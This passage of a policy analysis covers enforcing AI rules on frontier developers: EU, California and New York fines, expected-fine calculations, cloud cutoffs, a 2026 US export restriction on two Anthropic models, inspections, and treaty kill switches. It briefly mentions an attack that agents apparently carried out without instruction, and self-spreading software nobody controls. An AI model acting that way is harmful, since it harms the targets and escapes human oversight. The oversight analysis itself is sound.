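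Small companies get less protection under Article 101 than elsewhere in the Act. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains that under Article 99, which mostly concerns AI systems rather than models, a small firm faces the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. Article 101 has no such clause. For a company with €2 million in turnover, 3% of turnover is €60,000, but the maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million.

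California's penalties are much smaller. Its Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation when a large frontier developer fails to publish required documents, makes false statements about compliance or fails to report an incident, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A smaller frontier developer doesn't face this penalty, even if it fails to publish its transparency report.

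New York's RAISE Act, once in effect, will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that the state may also act against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. Companies therefore don't know exactly what they risk by not registering.

### Would a fine deter anyone?

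As an illustration, suppose a developer with no turnover trains a model that the EU's rules clearly cover and doesn't notify the Commission. If it has a 10% chance of being caught and would then pay the maximum, its expected fine is

0.10 × €15 million = €1.5 million.

That is an upper limit, because the Commission may impose a smaller fine and the developer may be unable to pay it.

A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 13.9 million chip-hours at the efficiency assumed earlier. At $3 per chip-hour, the rental price implied by OpenAI's review of its logs, the run costs about $42 million. The expected fine is roughly 4% of that cost, and even the full €15 million fine is less than half of it.

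The table applies the same 10% chance to other developers. The American rows each assume a single violation.

| Developer | Maximum fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU, no turnover | €15 million | €1.5 million |
| EU, €10 billion turnover | €300 million | €30 million |
| California, large developer | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York, large developer, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
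| Thirty-person company in either state | None | None |

The cost of the run shows whether a developer could afford the fine, but the fine's deterrent effect depends on what the developer gains by hiding the run. If notification costs only €500,000 in lawyers and paperwork, a developer that cares only about money should notify, because the expected fine is three times as high.

The result changes if the developer fears losing the model. Suppose it values the model at €40 million and thinks notification brings a 20% chance that the Commission will stop it from using the model. Notification then has an expected cost of €8 million, so the maximum fine of €15 million deters the developer only if the chance of detection is above 53%. A fine of this size can therefore enforce a duty that only involves paperwork, but it is too small to enforce a ban.

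Better detection would raise the expected fine without a change in the law. A legislature could also base fines on the cost of the training run, so that companies with large investors and no sales would still face a substantial fine.

### Cutting off customers and machines

A regulator can also act through the companies that connect a system to its users. China's regulator routinely does this through app stores and platforms. In the EU, the AI Office has some similar powers under *Article 75a* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of a July 2026 package of amendments. The article gives the office the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that removes unsafe products from sale. These powers cover AI systems built on their provider's own model and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

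Under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, a market surveillance authority can have content about a product taken off a website and, if that fails, have access to the site restricted. It must first show a serious risk that nothing else would eliminate. A missing notification alone would be a weak reason for using these powers.

A regulator may also be able to use other laws that don't require it to establish anything about the model. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened an investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act in January, after manipulated sexual images involving X's Grok tool appeared there. That law applies to what happens on the platform, regardless of how much compute went into the model.

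Cloud companies can cut off a developer that rents chips from them if it breaks their terms or if a court orders them to. This would stop the thirty-person company from using its model if it rented its 5,000 chips, at least until it found another supplier. If it owned the chips, the regulator would have to go to the building where they were kept.

### An export restriction on two models

The US government showed how quickly it could restrict a model in June 2026, when it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had disabled both models for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* reports. Anthropic probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's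 *United States government adopted export control directive*.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It didn't have to prove that Anthropic had broken any rule. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the letter relied on rules against helping the military intelligence services of specific countries, such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the department's concern a factual basis, but it sees no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the restriction.

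This power doesn't depend on registration, a compute threshold or the company's revenue, so in principle the department could send such a letter to the thirty-person company in Texas. It would first have to know about the company and judge its model dangerous. The letter would bar foreigners from the model, but the company's American staff could keep using it. Such a restriction can also harm bystanders, as in the June case, when every customer lost access for up to 18 days.

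### Searching the building and prosecuting the owner

Article 75a also lets the AI Office inspect business premises in the Union. Its officials can enter, copy records, question staff and seal rooms while the inspection lasts. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't demand the AI Office's case file. The AI Office can also order a company to keep its data. Without such an order, the company could delete a model and its logs within hours.

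These inspections concern AI systems, and Articles 91 to 93 give no similar right to enter a building to examine a model. The thirty-person company built a coding tool around its model, and that tool might count as a system under Article 75a. But the AI Office would have to connect its investigation to the tool, and an ordinary coding tool may not break any rule about systems. It is therefore uncertain whether the office could inspect the company's premises, although a regulator might especially need to in a case like this.

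Sealing a room for the length of an inspection is also much weaker than seizing the machines, which would normally require the police and a suspected crime. The fines described above are not criminal penalties, so a prosecutor would usually need another offence, such as hacking, fraud or export evasion. American prosecutors have used export law this way against alleged chip smugglers.

Criminal cases also need stronger proof. A prosecutor typically has to show beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed the offence, and often that they intended it. That would be hard in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to carry it out. A search warrant needs less evidence than a conviction, so a criminal investigation could still give a regulator access to records that it couldn't demand on its own.

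### Four difficult targets

The EU's rules cover a foreign developer that places a model on the Union's market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission's new powers also apply wherever the company has its headquarters, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer with many European customers has a strong reason to cooperate, but one with no customers, staff or property in the EU can ignore requests and fines. The AI Office can't inspect that developer's premises either, because it can inspect only those inside the Union.

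The Commission would then need help from the developer's own government, which may refuse. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The United States has more ways to pressure foreign developers because it can restrict their access to American chips and put their suppliers on its trade blacklist, as it did with Megaspeed.

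**An anonymous developer.** The Commission can't send a request or a fine to a developer it can't identify. It would have to start by asking the hosting company, app store or payment firm to cut off the service, while the police or a court tried to find out who had paid for the account. The developer could open a new account the next day, but each one gives investigators another payment to trace. This approach works best against a service that needs customers, because they have to be able to find it again.

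Once many people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't delete their copies, even if it deletes its own and takes down the official download page. Sharing sites and cloud companies could refuse to host the model, which would make it less convenient to use. Pressure on cloud companies could have some effect on the largest models, which need at least 13 H100s to run, but it would do little against smaller models that people can run at home.

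A recall is therefore much more useful before the weights are public. Testers sometimes report early enough for this, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. The EU could in theory use interim measures then, but it would need preliminary evidence of a breach, and a frightening test result doesn't by itself show that the developer broke a rule. After release, authorities would probably do better to warn likely victims and help them fix the weaknesses the model can exploit.

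**Software with no operator.** A fine is useless against a program that nobody controls. Investigators would have to find every machine it runs on and ask the owners to remove it, because any copy they missed could spread again. A cloud company could close an account that the software had rented, and the owner of a hijacked machine would normally be glad to help. If provenance tests identified the original model, its developer might know how to recognise or disrupt the copies.

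### Inspection and shutdown in proposed treaties

Proposed treaties would go further. In a challenge inspection, one country names a site where it suspects a violation, and inspectors visit at short notice, whether or not anyone has declared the site. Six of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such inspections. Four include kill switches, which would let an authority disable chips, and four would require official approval before training. Only two include licences for developers or users.

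Four of the eight proposals set compute thresholds (Al Ramiah et al., 2025; Scher et al., 2025; Miotti et al., 2025; Aguirre, 2025). The last column applies those thresholds to the thirty-person company's run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Proposal | Banned above | Licence or monitoring above | The company's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | Banned |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | Banned |
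| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Needs a licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Needs a licence |

Koopmanschap and Barten adopt an approach from Scher and colleagues in which owners would move all their AI chips into monitored facilities. If inspectors couldn't be confident about what some chips were doing, the operator would switch those chips off and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. As a last resort, the operator would shut down the whole facility by cutting its power from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this shutdown reliable even when other monitoring fails.

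The shutdown works only on chips already inside the system. Inspectors would first have to find a hidden data centre, and its government would have to let them in. In Iraq, inspectors gained the right to go anywhere only after the country lost a war. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify how countries should respond to a proven violation or what would make that response a deterrent. A treaty would have to specify the response in advance, because a government that has built a secret data centre is unlikely to switch it off just because inspectors ask.

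### The burden on small developers and open research

Licensing and searches could harm people who pose little risk. A large company already employs lawyers and security staff, but a start-up or a university group might have to hire them before it could begin a project. A developer might decide not to release an open-weight model if a regulator could later order a recall that nobody can carry out. Searches also affect companies that have nothing to declare, such as the owners of buildings that only resemble data centres.

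Legislators can avoid much of this by limiting duties to the largest training runs. At $3 per chip-hour and the usual efficiency, the minimum rental cost of a run that reaches each threshold is:

| Training compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $21,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | $210,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $21 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $210 million |

The objection that registration burdens developers is weak at 10^26 FLOP, because a developer that can spend $210 million on one run can afford to register. New York also exempts accredited universities' academic research. The objection is much stronger at 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring under Scher and colleagues' treaty would begin, because a modest research grant could pay for a run of that size.

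If duties apply only to large runs, the rules will miss a growing number of dangerous models as training methods improve. Legislators could respond by giving smaller developers light duties. For example, they could require a short notification at 10^25 FLOP, so that the regulator knows whom to contact, without making developers wait for permission. The regulator could then reserve compulsory testing for models that give it a specific reason for concern.

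Even with a high threshold, a regulator looking for a large undeclared run will check some data centres and cloud customers that turn out to be below it. Writing to them before sending inspectors would reduce the burden. For most small companies, a truthful reply should be enough, but the regulator will need some way to check replies from those with a reason to lie.
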